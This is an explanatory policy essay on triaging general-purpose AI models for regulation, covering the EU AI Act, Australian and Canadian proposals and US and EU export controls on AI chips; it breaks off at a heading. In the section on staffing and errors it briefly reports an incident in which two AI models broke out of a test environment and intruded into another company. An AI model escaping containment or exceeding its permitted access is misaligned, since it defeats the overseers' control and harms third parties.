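# How regulators can triage general-purpose AI models when every model meets the risk criteria

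## The problem: a test that every model passes

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for products and activities that could do more harm. The European Commission proposed a law of this kind for artificial intelligence in 2021, and the final version, the EU AI Act, was published in 2024. These laws mostly set rules according to what a product is for. That approach suits general-purpose AI models, the technology inside ChatGPT and its rivals, badly because people can put the same model to almost any use, including harmful ones. An official who asks whether such a model could cause serious harm will have to answer yes for every model on the market. Regulators then need another way to triage models, meaning to decide how much scrutiny each one gets. Export-control officials and gene technology regulators were working on versions of this problem decades before AI regulators faced it.

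### Models, systems and the people who handle them

A general-purpose AI model begins as a very large mathematical function that engineers train to guess missing words in text. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, treat this training method, called self-supervision, as perhaps the technology's most distinctive feature. To guess well, the model has to build some internal representation of language, which turns out to be useful for tasks nobody specifically trained it to do, such as summarising a contract or fixing a program. A task-specific model, by contrast, learns one task from labelled examples, such as old loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and a developer who wants it to do a different task usually starts from scratch.

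*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by what it can do. Such a model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different downstream products.

An AI system is a usable product built around a model. The model alone is roughly a file of numbers, and it becomes a system when a developer adds other parts, such as a user interface. Legislators wanted to keep the two notions separate for legal certainty, as *Recital 97* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains GPT models. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, typically contain a model and have some form of interface, so the European Commission applies both sets of rules to them.

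The border between a model and a system is less clear than this suggests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes legal definitions of "AI model" as sparse, fragmented and often merely derived from definitions of systems. The EU's list of definitions, for example, includes "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". This matters when a law gives the makers of models and the makers of systems different duties.

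A laboratory that trains a model and sells access to it is a provider, the Act's word for whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A software company then takes the model, perhaps fine-tunes it (trains it a little further on its own examples), and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. That company is also a provider, of a system, and the Act calls it a "downstream provider" because it builds on a model. An employer that buys the tool and runs it on its own vacancies is a deployer. The recruiter who operates the tool is the user, and the applicants bear the consequences without ever using it. One company can hold several of these roles, as OpenAI does with its models and ChatGPT. A person who chats with an assistant at home for private reasons is a user but not a deployer, because the Act's definition of deployer excludes personal,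 non-professional activity.

Downstream use is what others do with a technology after its maker releases it. Wang and colleagues point out that a company can fine-tune a model without knowing how it was built, and that the builders need not know how or why anyone will fine-tune it. So the people who know the most about the model may know very little about how others are using it.

### Why rules about uses work for a CV scanner

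If a program only ranks CVs, a regulator can classify it by its intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two routes by which a system becomes "high-risk", the category that carries the heavy duties. The first covers AI that is a product under certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party check. Software that looks for tumours in scans will normally qualify this way, as a medical device. The second is a list of sensitive uses, which includes employment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The rules apply to listed uses from December 2027 and to regulated products from August 2028, according to the European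 Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

A stated purpose helps the regulator by narrowing the possible harms to a few, such as a missed tumour or an unfairly rejected applicant, and by making testing possible. Wang and colleagues write that evaluators of a task-specific system know what to measure, can limit the inputs to those the system will receive, and can repeat one another's results. To test the CV scanner, for example, evaluators might hold back a few thousand old applications with known outcomes, run the program on them and compare its error rates for men and women.

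It also leaves most products alone, as intended. In 2021 the Commission estimated that high-risk applications would make up no more than 5% to 15% of all AI applications, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the political deal EU negotiators reached in December 2023.

Unlike a scanner, a general-purpose model might both rank CVs and read a patient's scan. In the Act, "intended purpose" is a property of systems, and the maker of such a model cannot honestly declare a purpose narrower than "many things". But under the position that EU governments adopted in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, model providers could have avoided regulation by excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. A model's legal status would then have depended on its usage policy rather than its abilities. The final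 Act has separate rules for each, sorting systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

### One model, three uses

Three parties might use the same model. A start-up builds a recipe app on it, and a software company builds an applicant-screening tool. A criminal gets a coding assistant that runs on it to write malicious code, such as a program that locks a hospital's files for ransom. Regulators can ask "could it cause serious harm?" about the model, each product built on it, and each use of those products.

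The question works well for a single use. Most people would answer no for dinner suggestions, even though these can go wrong (an allergen, some bad advice on home canning). The answer is yes for screening, which could shut a whole group of people out of jobs, and obviously yes for the ransom program.

The test still works at the level of the system, though less cleanly. It gives different results for the recipe app and the screening tool. The coding assistant is harder because it serves many honest programmers and one criminal, and the criminal alone is enough for a "yes" under "could". Even the recipe app is limited to recipes only as far as the start-up restricts it. If it passes whatever the customer types straight to the model, a customer can ask for code. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) notes that the Commission's draft guidelines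 address a similar difficulty with systems, including chatbots, whose providers have not clearly excluded high-risk uses.

Judged as a whole, a general-purpose model meets the risk criteria, because one harmful use is enough. Every competing model would meet them too. The Australian government at one point proposed to accept this and put all general-purpose models under mandatory rules.

The test uses the word "could", so a single harmful use is enough to meet it. If each use of a technology independently had a 1% chance of being seriously harmful, a product with one use would meet the criterion 1% of the time, one with ten uses about 10% of the time, and one with 500 uses more than 99% of the time. The numbers are invented and real uses are not independent, but it is still true that the more things a technology can do, the less anyone learns from hearing that one of them is dangerous. The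 Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but a "could" test ignores the probability. To include it, officials would need to know how often people use the model for each purpose, and most of that information is held downstream.

Wang and colleagues argue that because a model's uses share no common purpose, its applications tend to have only technical properties in common, such as the model's size and the computing power behind it. Rules based on those properties, they say, are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", so they would have regulators target uses and impacts instead. This seems right for the recipe app and the screening tool, because in both cases an identifiable business chose the use and can answer for it. It is much less convincing for the ransom program. A criminal declares no intended purpose and files no documentation, and the laboratory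 may be the only party in the chain whom a regulator can find before the damage happens. Wang and colleagues partly address this by proposing that regulation cover the whole chain of events leading to a harm and strengthen the constraints outside the AI, which here would presumably mean making hospital networks harder to break into. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* leans the other way. It concludes that rules for the most capable models extend the risk-based approach without abandoning it, because the large-scale risks specific to those models, called systemic risks, are by nature not tied to one application.

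### Two kinds of error and a fixed number of staff

A rule is over-inclusive when it catches harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses dangerous ones. Putting the recipe start-up through checks designed for recruitment software would be over-inclusion. A possible case of under-inclusion occurred in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the company Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the breach fell into a murky area for enforcement, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

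When a regulator has a fixed number of staff, including harmless models leaves officials less time to examine dangerous ones. Over-inclusion therefore creates a safety risk as well as unnecessary paperwork for harmless firms.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to demand documents from model providers, run evaluations and request access to models, backed by fines of up to 3% of global turnover. Stan put the unit that uses these powers at 36 people. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the Commission had earlier counted over 40 people in the AI safety unit, out of more than 140 in the whole office.

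Suppose a thorough evaluation takes six people three months. An office of 36 people can then do 24 a year if it does nothing else. Suppose also that 200 models are in scope and ten of them are dangerous, but nobody knows which. If the office picks its 24 at random, it will examine about one of the ten on average. If it spreads its staff evenly across all 200, each model gets about nine weeks of one official's time, but a thorough evaluation needs a year and a half. If a crude filter first cuts the 200 down to 40 and wrongly discards one of the dangerous models, picking 24 at random from those 40 will catch between five and six of the remaining nine on average. On these made-up figures, even a filter that makes a mistake is much better than no filter.

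This argument is limited because a law can cover a model without requiring full scrutiny of it. If most providers submit only a short filing and a few must do much more, the regulator has less work than if the law treats all providers alike. But the law then needs a way to pick out those few, which is the triage problem again.

### Five sorting devices

Regulators have about five ways to do this. They differ most in how they treat items that nobody anticipated when the rules were written.

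A positive list names what is controlled and leaves everything else unrestricted. Export-control lists of sensitive goods are the classic example. An item nobody thought of stays unrestricted until somebody adds it, so the typical error is leaving out something that should be controlled.

An exemption list reverses the default, so everything is regulated unless the list exempts it. Australian gene technology law works largely this way. An unforeseen item is regulated from its first day, even if it is harmless, until officials exempt it, so the typical error is over-inclusion. How the burdens of the two lists compare depends on how often each kind of error occurs and who bears the consequences.

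A catch-all control usually supplements a positive list. It extends controls to unlisted items when the end use or end user is dangerous, for example when an exporter knows that an ordinary pump is going to a weapons programme. It can cover an item nobody thought to list, but only if someone in the supply chain knows, or ought to suspect, where the item is going.

To set a numerical threshold, officials choose a measurable quantity and a cut-off. The EU, for example, presumes that a model belongs in its strictest tier if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A threshold can classify models that nobody foresaw, as long as someone can measure the quantity. Whether it classifies them correctly depends on how well the quantity reflects how dangerous a model is.

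Under case-by-case designation, an authority examines a particular item and rules on it. The Commission can do this for individual models that it judges to pose systemic risk. Nothing happens to an unforeseen item until the authority turns to it, but the authority can then consider whatever is unusual about it. This is the most precise of the five devices, but it also takes the most staff time per item, and staff time is scarce.

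Lawmakers usually combine these devices. The question is which of them, alone or together, would let a regulator with a few dozen technical staff focus on the dangerous general-purpose models when every model meets the risk criteria, and which dangerous models each choice would miss.

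## Why broad risk principles catch every model: Australia and Canada

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory rules for every general-purpose AI model, on the grounds that nobody can foresee everything people will do with one. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) set out ten "guardrails" for companies that develop or deploy high-risk AI. A company would have to publish who is accountable for the AI, manage its risks, check the quality and origin of its data, test it before release and monitor it afterwards, and make sure a person can intervene. It would also have to tell people when they are dealing with AI, let them challenge the results, share information with other firms in the supply chain and keep records. The tenth guardrail is a conformity assessment to show that the company has complied with the other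 nine.

This was a consultation paper, and officials had not yet decided whether to amend existing laws or write a new AI Act. Either way they needed a definition of "high-risk", because they wanted lower-risk AI to develop largely unimpeded. Companies would apply the definition to their own products, as the country's financial regulator understood the plan in ASIC's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). (ASIC is the Australian Securities and Investments Commission.)

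### Two categories and six principles

The Department described two categories of high-risk AI. The first covers AI with known or foreseeable uses, which the company assesses against a set of principles. The second covers "advanced, highly-capable" general-purpose models, whose applications and risks nobody can fully foresee.

The principles tell a company to consider the risk of harm to:

- (a) a person's human rights, where nothing justifies the interference
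- (b) a person's physical or mental health or safety
- (c) a person's legal position, including through defamation, or something similarly significant
- (d) groups of people, or the collective rights of cultural groups
- (e) Australia's economy, society, environment or rule of law

Principle (f) then asks how severe and how extensive those harms would be.

This works reasonably well for single uses. The Department judged that a service that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, since it can deny people work and discriminate between groups. Rostering software could be high-risk too, for instance if it ignored an employee's caring duties. A tool that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be high-risk, and face recognition that unlocks a phone would not necessarily be. The rostering example is debatable, but each example describes a use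 specific enough to debate.

### An ordinary language model, principle by principle

A company might license a language model to draft emails and summarise documents. The model isn't the best on the market, and nobody has tuned it for anything sensitive. The consultation paper contains most of the evidence needed to classify it.

Under (a), someone could use the model to rank job applicants, and the Department cites a hiring program that Amazon scrapped because it favoured men. Under (b), officials cite a Belgian man who reportedly took his own life in 2023 after a chatbot encouraged him to sacrifice himself to stop climate change, as an example of how "seemingly benign" systems can do harm. Principle (c) includes defamation, and any program that writes fluent prose about real people can defame them. Under (d), officials quote an international scientific report's warning that many widely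 used models learn mainly from data about Western cultures, and so may serve people from other cultures less well. Principle (e) covers disinformation and scams, and any model that writes good emails can also write convincing scam emails.

The email model meets all five principles from (a) to (e), so any sorting has to happen under (f). The Department suggested that a company consider who would be affected, how many people and how badly, how likely the harm is, and how well any safeguards work. A payroll firm can answer all of these questions. The developer of the email model can't, because the answers depend on how the model is used, which the developer doesn't control. If it answers for the worst use it can think of, the severity is always high. It could instead estimate the mix of uses across all its customers, but most of that information is held downstream.

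In its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), the Australian Information Industry Association, the country's main technology industry group, asked whether a use is high-risk if it offends against one principle or only if it offends against all of them. It argued that if one is enough, principles (a) and (e) are broad enough to catch uses with little real risk. The answer matters for narrow tools. A CV scanner might fail on human rights without threatening the national economy, so it could be excluded if a use must offend against every principle. The email model qualifies on either reading.

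ASIC took the opposite view, that the principles were "unlikely to be flexible enough" to capture general-purpose models, because they concentrate on the intended or foreseeable use of a system in a defined setting. The principles capture every general-purpose model if "foreseeable" covers anything a customer might predictably type, and none if it covers only what the developer had in mind for a particular setting. Neither reading helps a regulator with limited staff distinguish one model from another.

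### The argument from unforeseeable uses

The Department also gave reasons beyond the principles for putting general-purpose models in a separate category. It argued that people can apply these models in contexts their designers never considered, so nobody can list the risks in advance. The models can also do harm quickly and on a wide scale. By the time a particular harm becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it, so the duties have to apply before release. Officials pointed to food safety, medicines and chemicals as fields where governments already take precautions under this sort of uncertainty. They added that most highly capable models come from abroad, so matching other jurisdictions would save everyone trouble. The EU and Canada had each written some duties that applied to all general-purpose models.

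ASIC accepted this reasoning and supported covering every model. It also raised a danger that no company would spot by assessing itself. Many financial firms might each use AI in a way that looks low-risk, but if they all build on similar models or data, they may all make the same mistake at once, which could destabilise a market. This is a good argument for monitoring widely used models but a weaker one for monitoring all of them, since a model that three firms use can't lead many firms into the same mistake.

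If nobody can list a model's uses in advance, a law written only after the uses are known will come too late, so it makes sense to put some duty on the developer early. This argument most directly supports a duty to find out what the model can do. The Department did want this, through adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. But it does not follow that every model needs the same ten guardrails, because people can know something about a model's limits without knowing its uses. For example, a model that cannot write working code will not write ransomware, however inventive its users are. Fine-tuning weakens this point because a later developer can add abilities, though presumably only up to a limit set by the original model.

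Unforeseeability also gives officials no reason to review one model before another, because all these models share it.

Under the risk-management guardrail, the Department also expected developers of general-purpose models to address the risks of all their clients' foreseeable uses. This is a heavy duty, but foreseeable risks were not the reason for the separate category. Only testing and monitoring would do much about unforeseen risks.

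### Where the word "advanced" went

The consultation paper at first contained a way to sort models. When the Department introduced its two categories, it limited the general-purpose one to "advanced, highly-capable" models. Eleven pages later, it proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, which it defined as those capable of use, or of adaptation for use, "for a variety of purposes". That definition sets no minimum level of ability and tests only for versatility, which all these models share. The Department later asked how to adapt the guardrails for "low-risk and high-risk" general-purpose models, but none would be low-risk if the category is high-risk by nature.

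Officials seem to have known that this part was unsettled, because they asked about it. In Question 3, they asked whether the principles were clear enough or whether the law needed a list of uses, as in the EU and Canada, and how such a list could keep up with new uses. In Question 6, they asked whether the guardrails should apply to all general-purpose models, and in Question 7, they asked what would mark one as high-risk. They suggested judging a model against the principles, setting a cut-off of 10^25 or 10^26 in what they called FLOPS, or taking advice from scientists or government, and they left room for other indicators.

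Together these questions cover most of the ways a regulator might sort models: a list, a threshold and case-by-case judgement by experts. The wording of question 7 contains a slip, because the glossary defines FLOPS as operations *per second*, which is a speed, whereas the 10^25 figure in EU law is the total for a whole training run. If that wording had become law, the threshold would have caught no models, since 10^25 operations per second is about ten million times the speed of an exascale supercomputer.

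### The Canadian source

The Department adapted its definition of a general-purpose model from Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27. The Canadian government's original version of the act put most of its duties on "high-impact" systems but left that term to be defined entirely in later regulations. Businesses and members of parliament asked for a firmer definition. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, gave the committee studying the bill a set of amendments, which the law firm Fasken reviewed in *Bill C-27* (2023).

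The amendments named seven classes of high-impact system: employment decisions, decisions about whether and how to provide services to people, biometric data processing, content moderation and ranking on online platforms, health care and emergency services, decisions by courts and administrative bodies, and policing. The cabinet could add classes after considering how severe and widespread the harm might be and whether other laws already dealt with it. This was a positive list of uses, much like the one the EU was then negotiating.

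The amendments treated general-purpose systems differently, defining them as systems designed for use, or for adaptation, in many fields and for many purposes, including purposes nobody contemplated during development. Before putting one on the market, a developer would have to assess its possible harmful consequences, take measures against them and test whether the measures worked. The developer would also have to allow for human oversight, report serious incidents, keep records and publish a plain-language description. According to Fasken, the minister expressed concern about synthetic media that people can't detect, such as deepfakes, so developers of systems that generate content would also have to make their best efforts to ensure that people could recognise the output.

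Canada had therefore considered and rejected the step Australia later took. In an earlier letter, the minister acknowledged that systems such as ChatGPT could count as high-impact, but noted that the people the government had consulted thought them distinct enough to need their own rules, according to Mondaq's *Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry of Canada Releases Proposed Amendments*. Under the amendments, a system could be general-purpose, high-impact or both. The Department somewhat oversimplified the Canadian draft when it described it as assuming that all general-purpose AI is "inherently high-risk".

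Even so, the Canadian rules had no tiers within the general-purpose group. A small firm would have had to complete the same assessments for its writing assistant as OpenAI would for ChatGPT, and a regulator would have received both sets with no indication of which to read first.

None of this came into force. Bill C-27 was still in committee in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ends the session and kills unfinished bills. Australia had cited the bill within the previous four months as one of its two precedents for covering every model.

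### Who objected, and to what

Replies to the Australian consultation criticized the proposal on several points, the most basic being its definition of a general-purpose model. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* gives the example of a logistic regression (a simple statistical method) that sorts flowers into types. An analyst could rework it to sort trees. If that counts as "adapting" it, the flower classifier is a general-purpose model under the proposal's definition, and the guardrails apply to it. The Department had said that narrow AI can't move to other problems without "re-design", but the Reserve Bank pointed out that nobody had specified where adapting ends and redesigning begins.

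The Canadian wording would have avoided this problem because it covered systems *designed* for many fields, and nobody designs a flower classifier that way. The Australian version depended on what a model is *capable* of. This prevents developers from avoiding the rules by claiming modest intentions, but it also brings in many standard statistical methods. The Reserve Bank uses machine learning as one input among many in its forecasts and policy assessments, and it could not tell whether those would count as high-risk.

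A second group of objections concerned classifying all general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. The AIIA opposed this, saying it would wrongly catch customer service chatbots and small language models in non-critical applications. A customer service chatbot is a system, and a regulator can infer little about the underlying model from the fact that the chatbot is harmless. The small language model is a better counterexample, because it might be low-risk no matter who uses it. If regulators could specify how small a model must be to count as low-risk, they could start a list of exemptions.

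The AIIA's alternative was principles plus a short list of prohibited or restricted uses. Its suggested "blacklist" had four entries: manipulating vulnerable people, social scoring to refuse services, predictive policing based only on profiles, and emotion recognition to punish workers or students. It also proposed a "whitelist" of uses that serve the public good, starting with cybersecurity. The scheme would therefore apply to a model only when somebody put it to a listed use. Cybersecurity is also an awkward first entry for the whitelist, because a model that finds holes in a company's software for the defenders will find the same holes for an attacker. Exempting defensive use leaves open how regulators should treat the model itself.

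The University of Sydney's *USYD response to proposed mandatory AI standards* warned that uses could unintentionally be classified as high-risk, particularly if every system built on a general-purpose model were automatically high-risk. The recipe app would then inherit the status of the model it runs on, and the separate category for high-risk uses would add little. Swinburne University of Technology's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (McCosker, Locke and colleagues, 2024) said, somewhat inconsistently, that general-purpose AI cannot always be high-risk by default but that its broad capabilities warrant putting it in the high-risk category. The first factor it offered for judging general-purpose AI was intended application, which a general-purpose model doesn't have.

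Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, objected for a different reason. It supported the broad direction of the plan and wanted meaningful obligations on frontier laboratories. But its summary, on a page titled *Mandatory Guardrails*, argued that applying a single set of guardrails to all models, systems, developers and deployers was likely to produce "overregulation, underregulation, or both". Suppose, for example, that compliance costs $200,000 per model (an invented figure). A start-up that has adapted a small model for legal summaries might give up, while a laboratory that spent hundreds of millions on training would hardly notice the expense. If officials then soften the rules to save the start-up, they also soften them for the laboratory. Of all the objections, this is the closest to the triage problem.

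### Waiting, weighing or listing

The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) rejected the argument from unforeseeable uses. The Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, reasoned that rules against hypothetical harms will probably be ineffective, because nobody knows what the harms are, or too restrictive, because they cost more than they save. It preferred to "wait and see how the technology develops" and deal with real risks as they emerge. It also wanted officials to compare AI with what would happen without it, so they would judge a self-driving car against a competent human driver rather than an accident-free road.

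The Department and the Commission both started from the fact that nobody can predict the uses, but they drew opposite conclusions. They disagree about whether the harms will be slow and reversible enough for the law to catch up. The harms from an unfair hiring tool probably will be, since people can sue and firms can be made to pay. The Commission's case for waiting is much weaker for a model that helps somebody attack a hospital or make a weapon. The Hugging Face intrusion is also a problem for that case, because it happened during testing, before there was any downstream use to observe. But these objections apply to a few very capable models and don't justify putting the flower classifier under the same rules.

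Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024), responding for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, called for a risk matrix in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. The matrix would consider the setting alongside the likelihood of harm, its severity and the possible public benefit. They noted that a list of high-risk settings that simply said "health care" would include an AI tool that manages a hospital's stationery, though it affects no patient. Such a list might also miss a tool that secretly matches supermarket customers to their social media profiles, because supermarkets seem harmless. They added that a regulator should be able to confirm or change a company's own assessment, and that a minister should be able to designate particular systems or technologies.

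But they had no "concluded view" on general-purpose models and deferred to specialists. One of them, Edward Santow, sat on the expert group that advised the government on high-risk AI, so lack of familiarity wasn't the reason. Like principle (f), their matrix is weak here because it can't produce a score without a specific use.

Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) instead asked for explicit lists of high-risk, medium-risk and low-risk activities to prevent confusion. The Productivity Commission thought lists could give "false certainty" once they were incomplete or out of date. Both positions are plausible, but they mostly concern activities, so they don't settle how to classify general-purpose models.

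*Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024), written by thirteen academics, comes closer to an answer. It supports a new AI Act but proposes that the government specify which general-purpose systems are high-risk through binding instruments that it can update without passing new legislation. The proposal assumes that only some of these systems are high-risk and that officials will draw the line wrongly at first and have to move it, though they would still need to find a criterion for drawing it.

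### What Australia did instead

The government never announced a final answer to question 6. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, in an interim report on data and digital technology, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until reviews of existing law had identified the gaps. The National AI Plan, released in December 2025, omitted the guardrails. The government said it would build on existing laws, most of which apply whatever technology a company uses, and leave enforcement mainly to existing regulators. It also provided about A$30 million for an AI Safety Institute to test and monitor advanced AI from early 2026.

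The plan argued that established law should remain the foundation for handling AI risks, and it expressed a strong wish to attract investment and speed up adoption. It did not cite triage as a reason for dropping the guardrails. Its argument was close to the one the Productivity Commission had made in 2024, and would have been a reason to drop them even if officials had found a perfect way to sort models. Good Ancestors and others had objected that the rules should bear hardest on the most capable models, but the government never really answered them because it abandoned the rules before anyone had to design the tiers. The institute now faces a smaller version of the same problem, since A$30 million will not pay for thorough tests of every model on the market and its staff will have to choose which ones to test.

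## Export control: a list of controlled items backed by controls on end use

Under export controls, a company may sell almost anything abroad unless the government has listed the item or the buyer is dangerous. This is the opposite of the default Australia proposed for general-purpose AI. Export controls apply largely to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A corrosion-resistant pump can move acid through a fertiliser factory or a nerve-gas factory, and a fast chip can run an online shop's recommendations or a weapons laboratory's simulations.

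Nearly all buyers of pumps and chips are legitimate businesses, such as fertiliser factories and shops. Governments therefore keep their lists of controlled items narrow enough to exclude most pumps and chips, and back the lists with a catch-all control based on end use.

### Classifying one chip

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Exporters normally classify their own goods. Suppose a dealer wants to sell Nvidia's H200, a chip for AI data centres.

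The dealer begins with the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, such as electronics and computers. Each entry has a short code, and the one for fast chips is 3A090, where "3" means electronics and "A" means hardware.

The entry defines controlled chips by technical parameters, not brand names. The main one is "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the cut-offs in a rule of January 2025. A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter class, if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and its "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area, is at least 5.92. The density test stops makers from escaping the control by selling smaller chips in larger numbers. The H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit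 operations a second, so it scores about 15,840 (990 × 16), more than three times the main cut-off.

If the dealer were selling the controller chip from a simple washing machine, the chip would probably match no entry on the list. It would then be EAR99, the class for everything the regulations cover but the list doesn't. Most sales of EAR99 goods to most countries need no licence. The dealer can work this out from a datasheet in an afternoon, without taking up any official's time.

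The H200 is on the list, so its destination affects whether an exporter needs a licence, and the rules on destinations changed on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for several groups of countries, including those under a US arms embargo, such as China, and also for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. A sale to a Brazilian bank therefore needs a licence, although a sale to a Brazilian subsidiary of an American company is exempt if the exporter reports it. A sale to a French university needs no licence on the basis of destination.

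The dealer also has to check the end user and the end use under Part 744 of the regulations, which applies to EAR99 goods as well. The dealer must check whether the buyer is on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that the government considers a risk. The dealer also needs a licence if they know that the goods will help build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, or will go to certain military and intelligence users. For advanced chips, the licence requirement also depends on who owns the buyer, so a sale to the French subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence.

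Finally, a licence exception may remove the need to apply. One exception lets exporters send certain chips to China if they notify the Bureau at least 25 days ahead. It doesn't cover chips above the 3A090.a cut-off that the maker designed or marketed for data centres, so a powerful gaming card may qualify but the H200 doesn't. A dealer selling the H200 to a Chinese customer would therefore have to apply for a licence, which the Bureau used to presume it would refuse. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* left the H200's classification unchanged but introduced case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, provided they were already on sale in the United States.

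### The shared list, and how quickly a parameter ages

Much of the American list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that began work in 1996. The members keep a common list of arms and dual-use goods so that a buyer refused by one country can't just order from another. The arrangement isn't a treaty, and each member writes the list into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Other groups of governments draw up the lists for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological goods.

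Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement normally revise the list at a meeting each December, then need months to change their national rules. The American rule for the 2016 revisions, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, came out in August 2017. Some revisions only tidy the wording. In that rule, officials removed the phrase "adapted for use in war" from an entry because it hadn't made the text clearer, without changing the entry's scope. Other revisions matter more. In a later rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security deleted a separate American entry for read-out circuits, chips used in infrared cameras, because another entry on sensors now covered them.

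Every change needs consensus, and Russia is a member. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several other members have adopted matching controls on some new technologies without waiting for agreement.

The United States didn't wait for the group on AI chips either, and wrote entry 3A090 itself in October 2022. That version covered a chip only if it combined high processing performance with fast connections to other chips, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections. A year later the Bureau replaced the entry's main paragraph with simpler ones (Federal Register, 2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, below the 2,400 at which the milder class, 3A090.b, starts. The class starts at 1,600 for chips denser than the H20. In April 2025 the government nevertheless told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China,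 and Nvidia warned investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion.

By its own account, the Bureau changed or clarified the chip controls five times in 27 months, in October 2023, April 2024, October 2024, December 2024 and January 2025. These revisions are hard to blame on inattention, because chip companies know the thresholds and have a strong incentive to design products just below them. Lists also become outdated when officials keep controlling goods that have become ordinary, as they did with encryption.

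Even a list that changes this often saves a lot of work, because the Bureau never has to look at washing-machine chips. But it can't be the only control when companies release new products faster than officials can write entries.

### The European catch-all

The European Union's version is Regulation 2021/821. Its Annex I merges the lists from Wassenaar and the other groups, and a company needs an authorisation to export anything on it from the EU. Article 4 deals with goods that aren't on it. It applies when the goods are or may be meant for:

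- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo
- parts for military goods that somebody exported without permission

National authorities can inform an exporter that its goods may be intended for one of these uses, and the exporter then needs an authorisation. An exporter that is aware of such a use must tell the authority, which decides whether to require an authorisation. Member states may extend this duty to notify to exporters that have grounds to suspect such a use.

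The control lists cover certain well-sealed pumps if all the surfaces that touch the chemical are made of specified materials and the pump can move more than 0.6 cubic metres an hour. A weapons programme could instead buy three pumps that each move 0.5 cubic metres an hour, and the list alone would not restrict the sale. The catch-all in Article 4 would, provided that somebody knows who the customer is. The fertiliser factory could still buy the same three pumps without any paperwork. No change to the list's parameters could distinguish the two sales, because the pumps are identical and only the buyers differ.

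A drawback of end-use controls is that companies with no listed goods also have to think about their customers. American officials publish a set of "red flags", such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. Under the American rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company has deliberately avoided the facts, so a seller can't protect itself by asking no questions. A large manufacturer can buy screening software and hire lawyers, but a small one may find it cheaper to turn down every order from certain countries. Licensing statistics don't capture this over-inclusion.

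Even a careful exporter may not be able to find out much about the end use of its goods. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported that Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine contained at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components, most from American companies. Many were ordinary parts that pass through several distributors before they end up in a missile. In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where exporters needed no licence.

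A Chinese company can use a chip without receiving it, by renting computing time in someone else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mainly meant to deal with this. From 19 November 2026 an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must investigate their customers, including the customers' indirect owners. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers, because the Bureau doesn't see the same threat in them.

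So regulators have extended the catch-all further down the supply chain each time someone found a way around it, and more firms have to investigate. This may be reasonable for chips, which are expensive and which relatively few companies buy in bulk. Investigating the users of a general-purpose AI model is a much bigger job, because there can be hundreds of millions of them.

### Entry 4E091

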